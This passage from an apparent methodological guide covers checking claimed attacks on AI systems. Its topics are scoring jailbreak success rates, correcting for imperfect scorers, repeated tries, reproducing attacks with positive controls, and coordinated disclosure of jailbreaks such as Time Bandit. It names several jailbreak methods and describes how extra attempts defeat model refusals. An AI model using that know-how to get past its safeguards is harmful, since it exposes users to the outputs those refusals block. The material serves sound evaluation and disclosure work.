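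| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under two scorers and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna replies that the classifier's selection step chose. In 31 of them, Vicuna had translated the request back into English without answering it, which explains much of the disagreement between the scorers.

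Which scorer is stricter depends on the attack. The classifier counted far more successes than Qwen3-30B for translation but none for DeepInception, where Qwen3-30B counted 37.3%. Keyword matching can also be too strict. It counted 92% of the persuasion attacks on Vicuna as successes, while Qwen3-30B counted all of them. If both scored the same replies, some that Qwen3-30B rated useful contained a refusal phrase.

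The study has several limits:

- In half of the attacks the scorers may have judged different replies. Where an attack produced several replies to a request, keyword matching counted a success if any of them passed, Qwen3-30B took its own highest score, and a separate model chose the reply that the classifier would judge.
- Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and guided PAIR's search. Persuasion is its top-rated attack, which is suspicious, but it gave PAIR a fairly low rate.
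- Nobody checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts against human labels, so the study shows that the scorers disagree but not which one is right.
- The team ran the experiment once, on 50 requests and three small models.

The first limit does not explain the main finding. DeepInception, GCG, AutoDAN and the attack using harmful examples each supplied one reply per request, so the scorers had no alternatives to choose from. The average success rate for these four attacks is 52% under keyword matching, 7% under the classifier and 29% under Qwen3-30B.

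### Correcting for an imperfect scorer

A checker who knows how often a scorer is wrong can correct the total. The scorer's **sensitivity** is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its **specificity** is the share of real failures that it counts as failures. The observed rate is a mixture of real successes that the scorer caught and failures that it miscounted:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

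Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 marks 30% of attack attempts as successes. The true success rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. In 1,000 attempts, 200 would be real successes, of which the scorer marks 180 as successes, and 800 would be failures, of which it wrongly marks 120 as successes. So 40% of the reported successes are false, even though the scorer classifies 86% of attempts correctly.

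To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of the replies, and a small sample makes the corrected figure uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a 95% interval that includes this uncertainty. If the figures in the example came from 1,000 attempts, plus human labels for 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the interval would run from about 10% to 28%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because failures are so common here, so labelling extra failures would narrow the interval more than labelling extra successes. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and then dividing the remaining labels according to the errors found.

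The correction assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the replies whose success rate is being corrected. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems, and the scorer is right about 80% of the replies from each. It reports success rates of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because its errors are mostly false successes on the first and missed successes on the second. The human labels should therefore cover every victim and every kind of attack in the comparison.

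Maple and colleagues show that scoring is difficult even for a large project. People labelled 859 replies to calibrate the scorers for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The team had fixed that set before adding two of the attacks, so it contained no examples of them. Nine reviewers labelled an initial 40 replies and agreed well on whether a reply was unsafe (0.88 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), but less well on the two judgements behind that verdict (0.54 and 0.63). A single reviewer labelled the rest. The automated scorers tended to label safe replies unsafe, and the team dropped one attack from the results because the scorers could not handle it.

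Reporting the difference between attacked and plain requests, as that benchmark does, removes part of the problem. If the error rates are the same in both conditions, the false successes cancel:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With the figures from the example, an observed increase of 7.5 percentage points would correspond to a true increase of 10. But an unusual attack may produce unusual replies, in which case the error rates differ and the false successes no longer cancel.

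*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the corrected result becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small, as it is for a poor scorer. A negative result is another warning sign, because it means the scorer reported fewer successes than its false alarms alone should have produced, so the sample was unlucky or at least one of the error rates is wrong.

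*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for AI agents that handle transactions, found that one judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. It concludes that a judge's reported rate of 0%, on its own, puts no limit on the true rate. Human labels make a limit possible by showing what share of real successes a scorer catches. If a scorer catches 20% of them and reports none in 1,000 attempts, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. But if it catches none of the successes that a new attack produces, a reported zero puts no limit on that attack's true rate.

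### How many attempts are enough

Even with perfect scoring, a small sample leaves the win rate uncertain. Wang and colleagues' Go adversary won 36 of 50 games (72%) against KataGo at ten million visits, with a 95% interval of roughly 58–84%. This is ample evidence that KataGo can lose at this setting, but not that its loss rate is close to 72%.

This range is a Clopper-Pearson interval, the kind that Wang and colleagues used. It contains every true win rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower. The more familiar formula used earlier for the patched KataGo is an approximation that works for thousands of games but not for a few dozen. If the attack wins none of 50 games, that formula gives 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the attack can never win.

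In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested that formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 attempts, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with smaller samples. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes, and find the Clopper-Pearson interval safe but slightly too wide.

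For zero wins in 50 games, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which is about 7%. Against the retrained KataGo of May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits, but 119 of 2,050 (5.8%) at 11 visits. If its true win rate at 32 visits had also been 5.8%, it would have lost all 50 games about 5% of the time. The result at 32 visits is good evidence that the attack had become weak, but only modest evidence that the extra search had weakened it further. To show with similar confidence that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a checker needs about 300 attempts without a success.

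These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and often they are not. Suppose a jailbreak always works on 10 of 50 requests and never on the other 40. Trying each request 100 times gives 1,000 successes in 5,000 attempts, and the simple formula gives 20% ± 1 point. But the sample for predicting how the attack will do on new requests is only 50, so the uncertainty is about 11 points. Similarly, if two game-playing programs use no randomness, 50 games between them may be identical.

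### Repeated tries

If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

At 2% per try, this comes to about 87% over 100 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and the scorer measures each accurately. They found that a paper reporting an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one clearly broke the first condition. The new method generated 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one for scoring. The older method generated only one reply.

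To test whether the settings made the model more vulnerable, they repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting with one reply per request, but with 49 replies it rose as the replies became more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but it also gave many requests that had always failed a small chance of succeeding, so they often succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

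The researchers also compared attacks with simple repetition. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness set very high, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best attack in a large earlier comparison had reached 88% with a similar number of tries. The scorers differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Both figures also overstate the danger, because many of the "harmful" requests were not harmful. In the category for political activities, the researchers judged that only one request in ten clearly broke OpenAI's rules. When testing an attack, a checker should give plain requests as many tries as the attack gets.

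Nguyen and colleagues tried each request repeatedly at ordinary randomness. On a single try with no attack, none of the three scorers counted any successes for Llama 2 on the 50 requests. After 100 tries per request, keyword matching counted a success for every request, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3-30B for 50%. The researchers' informal reading put the figure at about 42%. More tries produce more scoring errors as well as more real successes. If a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, it will report a success for about 39% of requests after 50 failed tries at each. A checker should therefore measure the scorer's error rates for the whole procedure, including the choice of the best reply.

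The number of tries can change which attack looks better. In another experiment on Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one try each, while rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25 tries each. When each attack could supply at most five replies, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

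The formula can't reliably turn an average success rate for one try into a rate for many, because some requests succeed more often than others. If half the requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 2% per try. After 100 tries per request, the attack will have succeeded on about 49% of the requests, but the formula gives 87%. The checker needs to run the repeated tries, or at least know the success rate for each request.

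A success rate based on many tries is the relevant figure for an attacker who can ask 100 times without penalty, since that attacker needs only one success. Whether 100 tries are realistic depends on the threat model. Anthropic notes that outside its public challenge it could investigate users who repeatedly set off its filters, and that real attackers would have no grader to tell them which replies were good. The most useful report plots the success rate against the number of tries, for both the attack and plain requests.

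### The best run, and the same run on another day

Researchers usually develop many versions of an attack and publish the best, whose score will partly reflect luck. If 20 versions of a Go adversary each had a true win rate of 50% and played 50 games, the best record would be about 63% on average. Choosing the version with one set of games and reporting its results on a new set removes this bias. A very large sample also limits the effect of luck. Wang and colleagues played about 50 games with each saved version of their cyclic adversary but more than 1,000 with the strongest, so luck in choosing the version can't explain its win rate of over 95%.

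For a jailbreak, the new set should contain new requests, and new victim models if the claim covers models in general. Maple and colleagues chose the configurations of their attacks that worked best on three models they meant to keep out of the final benchmark. They later found that one of the three, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the benchmark's eight victims. They kept it and disclosed that their results may exaggerate its weakness.

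A single run of 1,000 requests doesn't measure how much a hosted model varies between runs, even if its confidence interval is narrow. The checker should repeat the complete experiment on several days and report every run. Alternating attacked and plain requests within each run ensures that a change by the provider affects both.

The harness should also log every call, including failed ones. If it automatically resends a request after a time-out or a refusal, an attack described as a single try may have had several.

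The scorer may also be a hosted model, and Souly and colleagues warn that its results may stop being reproducible if the provider changes it. Saving the victim's replies solves this, because the checker can score the same text again later. If the total changes, the scorer has changed, not the victim.

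## Reproducing the attack independently, and reading a failure

An attack can pass every check on its code and scoring and still depend on something only the original team knows, such as a setting nobody wrote down. Someone else has to carry out the attack to test for this. A success is usually easy to interpret, but a failure could mean that the original claim is false, that the victim has changed, or that the person reproducing the attack made a mistake.

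### Four ways to reproduce an attack

An outsider can rerun the authors' package, run their attack against the unmodified release, reimplement the attack from its description, or try it on the deployed system.

| Route | What a success shows | What else could explain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' package | The published code produces the published figures | The checker's hardware or software differs from the authors' |
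| Run the authors' attack on the unmodified release | The attack works without the authors' changes to the victim | The checker connected the two programs wrongly, or the attack needs preparing again for this victim |
| Reimplement the attack | The result does not depend on the authors' attack code | The new code has a bug, or the description omits something |
| Test the deployed system | Users are exposed | A filter blocked this version of the attack, or the provider has updated the system |

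A rerun usually takes little work and can reveal missing files, misreported figures and results that came from one lucky run, but it can't reveal bugs in the original code because it repeats them. For example, the same attacks would have failed in a rerun of the original evaluation of Sabre, the image defence. Rerunning the faulty attack on the multi-resolution defence would have reproduced its success, and the attack would again have exceeded the limit on pixel changes.

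A reimplementation avoids those bugs but usually adds some of its own. Most mistakes in the code that searches for an attack make the attack weaker, so a reimplementation is much better at confirming a claim than at refuting it. But mistakes in the scorer or in the limits on the attacker can create a false success, so the new team still has to check both.

A checker with a small budget should first run the authors' attack on the unmodified release. If it succeeds, that answers the main question, and the checker can skip the rerun on the fork. If it fails, the checker should run it on the authors' fork. Success there shows that the package works, and the most likely cause of the earlier failure is then the authors' changes to the victim. Failure on both suggests a problem with the checker's installation.

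Neither run needs many games when the claimed success rate is high. An adversary that truly wins 97% of its games, as the cyclic adversary did against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, has a more than 99% chance of winning at least eight games in a run of ten.

Reimplementation takes longer, but it is worth the effort when a lot depends on the claim, when the authors won't release their code, or when you have reason to distrust their harness. A test of the deployed system is necessary only if the claim is about that system, and it should come after the attack has succeeded on something simpler. The researchers who tested traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars worked in this order, so when most of the attacks failed there, they had good reason to attribute the failures to the cars rather than to their own patches.

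### How often reproduction works

No one has measured how often outsiders can reproduce attacks on AI systems in general, but studies of two neighbouring fields give some idea.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reported on attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. An attempt generally succeeded if the new code confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. Raff allowed some leeway for very large effects, so a method reported as 700 times faster still passed if the new version was 300 times faster. By these standards, 162 attempts (63.5%) succeeded.

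Raff made every attempt alone, including some on unfamiliar topics, which probably lowered the rate. But a sizeable share of the papers described popular methods that others had already reproduced and explained, which probably raised it.

Raff did not record the reasons for failure at the time, but later recalled four common ones:

- The notation or wording was unclear.
- The paper left out a step of the method.
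- The paper gave a formula but not its gradient, and Raff's own derivation produced different results.
- The paper omitted a setting that seemed minor but made a big difference.

Raff rarely suspected that the original result was false. One successful reproduction took four and a half years of intermittent work, so some of the 93 failed attempts might have succeeded with more time.

Asking the authors seems to help a great deal. Raff emailed authors about 50 papers, and the reproduction succeeded for 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may not explain the whole difference, because authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may encourage the person doing the work. Even so, an email takes little effort and should come before weeks of debugging.

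The other study concerns ordinary software flaws, where the person reporting a flaw often supplies a **proof of concept**, a file or short program that triggers it. In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) tested whether flaws could be reproduced from such reports. Five experienced analysts tried to reproduce 368 memory errors, flaws that let an attacker corrupt a program's memory, in Linux software. They followed the published instructions and filled any gaps with standard defaults, so that the results would reflect the quality of the reports rather than the analysts' ingenuity.

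They reproduced between 4.5% and 43.8% of the flaws a website covered when they used only that site's reports. Combining every public source raised the overall rate to 54.9%, or 202 flaws. They then spent about 2,000 more hours on the 166 failures, roughly 12 hours each, and reproduced another 151, which brought the final rate to 95.9%.

So 91% of the reports that failed at first turned out to describe real flaws. The figure could well be lower for new claims about AI systems. Most of the 368 flaws already had an entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so they probably included fewer false reports than unscreened claims do.

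The details most often missing were not always the ones that mattered:

| Detail missing from all public sources | Share of the 202 early successes | Share of the 166 early failures |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 0% | 25.9% |
| How to trigger the flaw | 6.9% | 50.0% |
| Operating system | 17.3% | 29.5% |
| Software configuration | 94.1% | 80.1% |
| Installation options | 96.5% | 93.4% |

The first row shows zero because the study counted any report without a proof of concept as an early failure. Nearly all the reports omitted installation options, but the defaults were often good enough. Instructions for triggering the flaw mattered more. Some proofs of concept, for example, only generated a second file, which the analyst then had to feed to the right program. A jailbreak paper can have a similar gap if it prints the prompt but omits the system prompt or the order of the messages.

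Mu and colleagues also found and fixed errors in 33 of the proofs of concept, including typos and missing files.

One of their cases closely resembles the problem of a modified victim. Reports claimed that version 8.6 of coreutils, a set of basic Linux tools, had flaws. The analysts could not trigger them on a system such as Ubuntu because the flaws were in a patch that SUSE, another Linux distributor, had added to its own copy. The reports had attributed real flaws to the wrong version of the program.

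### Attacks rebuilt by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of this work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used them to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks in an average of 28 minutes each. One agent reads the paper and writes a plan, a second turns the plan into code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The team then ran each rebuilt attack on the original paper's victim model, using the same scorer where feasible, and compared the success rates.

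The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the success rates beside them, and recalculating from those rates gives an average of 5.9.) The rebuilt rates ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. Eighteen of the 30 rebuilds were within five points, and six were off by more than ten.

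These figures would mean less if the agents had adjusted their code to match the published rates. Their access to those rates was too limited for them to do this freely. The planning agent was told to read the entire paper, including its results, but the coding and checking agents were told to work from the plan and not to read the paper.

The larger problem is that the system repaired a rebuilt attack only when its success rate fell more than ten points short of the paper's. Another agent then looked for differences that might explain the gap and revised the code. The system kept the revision if the attack scored no lower than before. It had no equivalent step for attacks that scored too high.

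This procedure favours agreement with the published rates, because it gives a second chance to the rebuilds that most contradict them. It affected six attacks, which had been 16.2 points short on average. Without it, the average gap for all 30 would have been about 7.5 points instead of 5.9. Many of the repairs probably fixed real mistakes, so the results still have some value, but the average gap partly measures how well the system can bring a low result up to a known target. A stricter test would freeze the code before comparing its result with the published rate, and would report that first result.

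The four rebuilds that scored more than ten points above the published figures are some evidence that the agents were not simply matching those figures. They also show that a rebuilt attack can be stronger than the original. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest excess partly to more persistent retries, which change the attacker's budget.

Most of the rebuilds were also not fully independent. For 22 of the 30 attacks, the agents consulted the authors' code and followed it where the paper was unclear, so they could have copied its mistakes. These 22 averaged 2.0 points above the published rates, while the eight that the agents built from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below.

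A direct comparison on five attacks gave a larger difference. The agents' versions succeeded 66.5% of the time on average when the agents had only the papers, and 86.3% when they also had the authors' code. The published average was 77.0%. For one attack, access to the code added 48.6 percentage points. A checker who rebuilds an attack from its paper and gets half the published success rate therefore has only weak evidence against the published rate.

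The comparison is also limited because half of the 30 published rates were above 90%. When an attack nearly always works, a rebuild can differ from it in important ways and still have a similar success rate. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compared four of the rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand and found no changes to the main mechanisms.

### Why a failure is weak evidence

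How much a failed reproduction should count against a claim depends on how often the same checker would succeed with a true one. Let *t* be the probability that the claim is true before the test, *s* the chance of reproducing it if it is true, and *f* the chance of appearing to reproduce it if it is false. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true is

t(1 − s) / [t(1 − s) + (1 − t)(1 − f)]

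Suppose a checker starts out 80% confident in a claim, would reproduce 60% of true claims, and would wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. After a failure, the checker should still be about 63% confident. If the checker could reproduce 95% of true claims, a failure should lower its confidence from 80% to about 17%. To make a failure informative, the checker has to show that the attempt would probably have worked on a system with the weakness.

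Installing a well-known version of the attack is not enough to show this. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise results from AttackBench, their comparison of 102 attacks on image classifiers. They score each attack by how close it comes to the best result any tested attack achieved on the same model, across all sizes of change to the image. On a standard image set, the AdvLib software library's version of APGD, an attack that adjusts its step size automatically, scored 90.9%, while the version in another library, ART, scored only 26%.

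The ART version was much worse at finding weaknesses, though it did not necessarily fail 74% of the time, because these scores are not success rates. Someone who used it could easily mistake a vulnerable model for a robust one. Cinà and colleagues say such differences between versions often come from small details, such as how many times an attack restarts or which quantity it tries to minimise.

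Using a second library does not always help, because libraries can share a mistake. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examined the four most widely used libraries for this kind of attack: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four had the same flaw in their versions of PGD, a standard attack that changes an image in many small steps. They returned the image from the last step, even if it did not fool the classifier and an earlier one did. In one defence's original evaluation, the attack found a successful image and then discarded it in 23% of cases.

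Four teams could each have used a different one of these libraries, failed to break the same defence, and taken their agreement as strong evidence that the defence holds. Current versions may no longer have the flaw, so a checker should look at the code of the version in use.

Pintor and colleagues suggest several ways to detect a broken attack, three of which are easy to apply:

- Remove the limit on how much the attack may change the input. An image attack with no limit can reach any picture, including ones that belong to another class, so it should always succeed.
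- See whether the attack is still making progress when it stops. The original evaluation of one defence stopped after 10 steps and left the classifier 48% accurate. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell to zero.
- Record every intermediate attempt and keep the best one, not the last.

They warn that an attack can pass all their checks and still miss a weakness that a better attack would find.

### Positive controls

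A **positive control** is a victim the checker already knows is vulnerable. If the attack fails on it, the checker should not trust the same attack's failure on another victim.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, worked out how to make a positive control from almost any image classifier. They alter the victim deliberately, so that a successful attack must exist:

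1. Take a test image and make many slightly altered copies. Some are well within the limit on the attacker's changes, and others are exactly at it.
2. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the copies within the limit in one class, and the copies at the limit in another.
3. Confirm that the new classifier sorts all these images correctly. If it does, each copy at the limit is an adversarial image that the attack could find. If it doesn't, skip this test image.
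4. Run the attack. Across all the test images, it should find an adversarial image at least 95% of the time.
5. Try a similar number of random changes. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the control is too easy to tell a good attack from a bad one.

The control keeps most of the original network, so it also keeps many of the features that might hinder an attack on the real victim.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations had used attacks that were too weak, and it flagged 11. In the worst case, the attack found only 4% of the planted weaknesses. The code let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack, when it should have stayed fixed. After the researchers corrected this and gave the attack more steps, the attack passed the control every time. The same correction reduced the real defence's accuracy under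 attack from 60.15% to 1% or less.

The test missed the other two for different reasons. One evaluation used a sound attack but gave it the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. The attack therefore tried to move each image away from the predicted class, which could correct the error if the network had already misclassified the image. The control couldn't reveal this because its classifier gets every starting image right, so the predicted and correct labels are always the same.

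For the other defence, the control was too easy. Random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so even a weak attack could pass. The researchers could not find a way to make the control harder.

A failed control is a reason to distrust an attack's failures against real defences, but the attack's successes still count. For four of the defences, the stronger attacks that had broken them scored below 95% on the control. Those attacks were probably not the best possible, but each had greatly reduced the accuracy of the real defence.

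KataGo's old networks can serve as positive controls for the cyclic attack. Before testing a current network, a checker can run the published adversary against the June 2022 network it originally beat. If the adversary wins nearly every game at 4,096 visits and then loses to the May 2023 network with everything else unchanged, the difference must come from the networks. If it loses to both, the checker has probably made a setup mistake.

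For a jailbreak, the control could be a model with public weights on which several teams have already reproduced the attack. It should run through the same harness and scorer as the real test, because a control that skips part of the process can't reveal mistakes in that part. It also has to refuse the same requests when the checker sends them without the jailbreak; otherwise, even a broken jailbreak would look successful.

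### Diagnosing a failed attempt

Mu and colleagues reviewed the flaws they had at first failed to reproduce. The default way of triggering the flaw was wrong in 74 cases, the installation options in 43, and the proof of concept in 38. The software version was the problem only once, because nearly all the reports had named it. Mu and colleagues therefore recommend first checking how to trigger the flaw.

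For an AI system the version should come first, because names for hosted models can change their meaning and comparing file hashes takes only minutes. After that, a checker can work through the possible causes in this order:

1. The checker tested the wrong version. The hash, commit or dated name differs from the one in the claim, and the attack works as soon as the checker loads the right version. If the identifiers already match, the cause lies elsewhere.

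2. The developer has repaired the victim. The attack works on the version in the claim but fails on later ones, and the failures begin after a relevant change. To see this, the checker needs to run the attack on several releases in order. *ARVO* (2024), a collection of reproducible software flaws, shows what records make this possible: the input that triggers the flaw, the patch that fixes it, and working copies of the program from before and after the patch. This is impossible for a hosted model if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

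3. A setting has changed. The version is correct, and the attack starts working when the checker restores one setting to its original value. The passing attack on KataGo worked at 8 visits but not at 32, so a checker who used the higher number would have seen it fail on exactly the right network.

4. The reimplementation is faulty. The authors' code, or a set of successful inputs that they saved, still defeats the victim in the checker's harness, but the new code does not. This result also shows that the checker has the right victim and a working scorer, which leaves the new attack code as the likely cause. If the authors have released neither code nor inputs, failure on a positive control is the best available sign.

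5. The checker made too few attempts. The published success rate is inside the confidence interval for the checker's result, and the gap closes with more attempts and no other change.

6. The original claim is false. The version and settings match, the attack passes a suitable positive control, the sample is large enough, and the authors' own successful inputs fail on the unmodified release. The most convincing evidence is a cause that the checker can switch on and off. If the attack works only while the authors' change to the victim or their scoring error is in place, the checker has explained both the original success and the later failure.

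More than one of these can be true at once. A checker may correct the version and find that the attack now works, but only half as often as the paper reported, because a setting is still wrong. It is therefore best to change one thing at a time and repeat the positive control after each change to the harness.

Sometimes a checker rules out the first five causes and finds no error in the original work, which leaves the claim unconfirmed but not shown to be false. Nobody fully explained why David Wu could not reproduce the early pass once KataGo used search, and Mu and colleagues still had 15 unresolved reports after all five analysts had tried to reproduce them.

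## Verifying an exploit that cannot be published

The quickest way to diagnose a failed reproduction is to run the inputs that worked for the original team. Sometimes the team should not release those inputs, such as a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a chemical weapon, because they would help a criminal as much as a verifier. But withholding them also hides any mistakes the team made, such as a harness that miscounts or a change to the victim's code that made the attack work.

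A repair can remove whatever evidence there was that an exploit worked. Once a developer has changed a hosted model and withdrawn the old version, rerunning the attack can't show whether it ever worked, because it will fail either way.

### Coordinated disclosure and the evidence to keep

The usual compromise for ordinary software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and waits an agreed time, traditionally a few months, before publishing so that the developer can repair it first. Each of the five steps produces evidence that may be impossible to collect later.

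1. The finder sends a private report. Under NCC Group's *global vulnerability disclosure policy*, the security firm's researchers draft a technical advisory before they contact the vendor. For an AI system, the report should contain the exact inputs, complete transcripts with times, the version or dated name of the model, the settings, the number of attempts, and every change the finder made to the victim.
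2. The developer acknowledges the report. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a secure web form that accepts anonymous reports but lets finders leave contact details, so that the developer can ask questions. This advice is in the NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*. Both sides should keep the dated acknowledgement, and the developer should save a working copy of the system as it is that day.
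3. The developer tries to reproduce the flaw. It should record which version it tested, how many attempts it made and how many succeeded, even if none did.
4. The developer repairs the system. It should run the saved exploit on the old and new versions, which should differ only in the repair. It should also send both versions ordinary requests, because a model that now refuses everything would pass the first test.
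5. The finder and the developer publish. They can usually give the versions, dates and success rates even if the exploit has to stay secret.

The finder can also publish a hash at the first step, to prove later what they had without revealing it now. They put the exploit, the transcripts and the version identifiers into one file, join a long random number *r* to the end, and publish

h = H(file + r)

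where H is a standard hash function. Nobody can work back from *h* to the file, and the finder can't later produce a different file with the same hash. The random number is there because a jailbreak may be only a sentence long. Without it, someone could hash likely sentences until one matched.

The hash shows that the finder had the file by the date of publication, but not that the exploit worked, because anyone can hash an invented transcript. For a hosted model, the best check that the exploit worked is the developer's logs, which record the same conversation separately. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of 100 untested exploits and later reveal only the one that worked, so a verifier should ask how many hashes the finder published.

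### Why a success rate fits badly into a system for bugs

Most software flaws can be tied to specific versions of a program. The CVE catalogue numbers each flaw and records which versions it affects. For example, CVE-2026-96893, published in October 2026, concerns the programming platform GitLab. It affects versions from 19.1 up to but not including 19.2.8, and similar ranges in two later series. A tester can therefore compare the versions just before and just after the repair.

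Flaws in machine-learning software often fit this system well. The GitLab entry is one of 19 listed in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a class in which a product builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's text from the developer's instructions. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* describes CVE-2026-87988, in which Mistral Vibe approved some commands without the expected limits on which files they could reach. Both faults are in the software around the model, where a programmer can correct them.

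A jailbreak is harder to describe in this way because it exploits what the model has learned and may work only some of the time. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success, and might honestly reply that the flaw does not exist. It takes about 60 attempts to reduce that chance below 5%. The same developer might attempt a repair, try the jailbreak ten more times and wrongly conclude that the repair worked. The two sides therefore need to agree on a number of attempts, a scorer and a success rate that would count as fixed.

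Many jailbreaks also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argues that universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, are coordination problems rather than bugs in one vendor's product. It adds that releasing capable models with public weights leads to fine-tunes that the developer can't control. The developer can repair its own copy, but it can't recall the altered copies that other people already have.

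Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a separate process for these cases. They use the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, which would cover biased answers as well as jailbreaks. This definition removes the need to prove that a statistical failure is a security vulnerability, but it depends on developers stating clearly what a model is for. If a developer describes its model only as a helpful assistant, the two sides could keep arguing about whether a reply is a flaw.

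### What a CERT note establishes

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has passed vulnerability reports between finders and vendors since 1988 and publishes numbered notes about the results. Some of its 2025 notes concern ordinary flaws in machine-learning tools, including one in PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier, while others concern jailbreaks.

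CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak nicknamed Time Bandit. According to SC Media, it was discovered in November 2024, and its finder went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC published the note on January 30, 2025. It replicated the jailbreak several times in a row, and journalists at BleepingComputer also got it to work. These replications are good evidence that the flaw was real, but they don't provide a success rate for measuring the effect of a fix.

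A second note shows why a coordinator is useful when an attack affects several vendors. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two such techniques under a single number, VU#667211. The note's machine-readable version names Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek and has a field for products known not to be affected. An entry in that field needs the same evidence as a claimed exploit, including the version tested and the number of attempts.

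A CERT or CVE number does not by itself prove that anyone outside the original team reproduced a flaw. To confirm that, the reader needs a statement of who ran the attack and what they ran it on.

### Who can verify in private

| Verifier | What it can test | Interests that could affect its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The deployed system, its logs and its old versions | It wants to repair real flaws but also to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits |
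| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | The public release or service, and whatever the two sides send | It has no product to defend but needs vendors to keep cooperating |
| A government institute | Systems that developers agree to share | It wants to inform governments and improve security, but could lose its access |
| An outside expert under a confidentiality agreement | Whatever the agreement allows | The expert may depend on whoever chose or paid them |

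The developer is best able to test an exploit but has the most to lose from confirming it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules. It also cites a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks could later help people sue its developer. A developer might therefore prefer to leave a report unanswered.

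Governments have begun to act as verifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute has specialists who look for weaknesses in companies' models and safeguards, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Voluntary cooperation probably gets the institute better access than a hostile investigator would have. But a company could end the arrangement after an embarrassing finding, so the institute's silence about a claim is weak evidence that the claim is false.

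An outside expert may be the best choice to verify an attack on a modified victim. The attackers give the expert their fork and exploit in confidence, and the developer supplies the unmodified release directly. The expert can then run the parity and revert tests and publish the four failure rates with the number of attempts, the scorer, the version identifiers and a hash of the exploit. Readers learn whether the changes caused the failure but not how the attack works. Both sides should agree beforehand that the expert may publish any verdict, and the expert should disclose who paid.

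### What the laboratories accept

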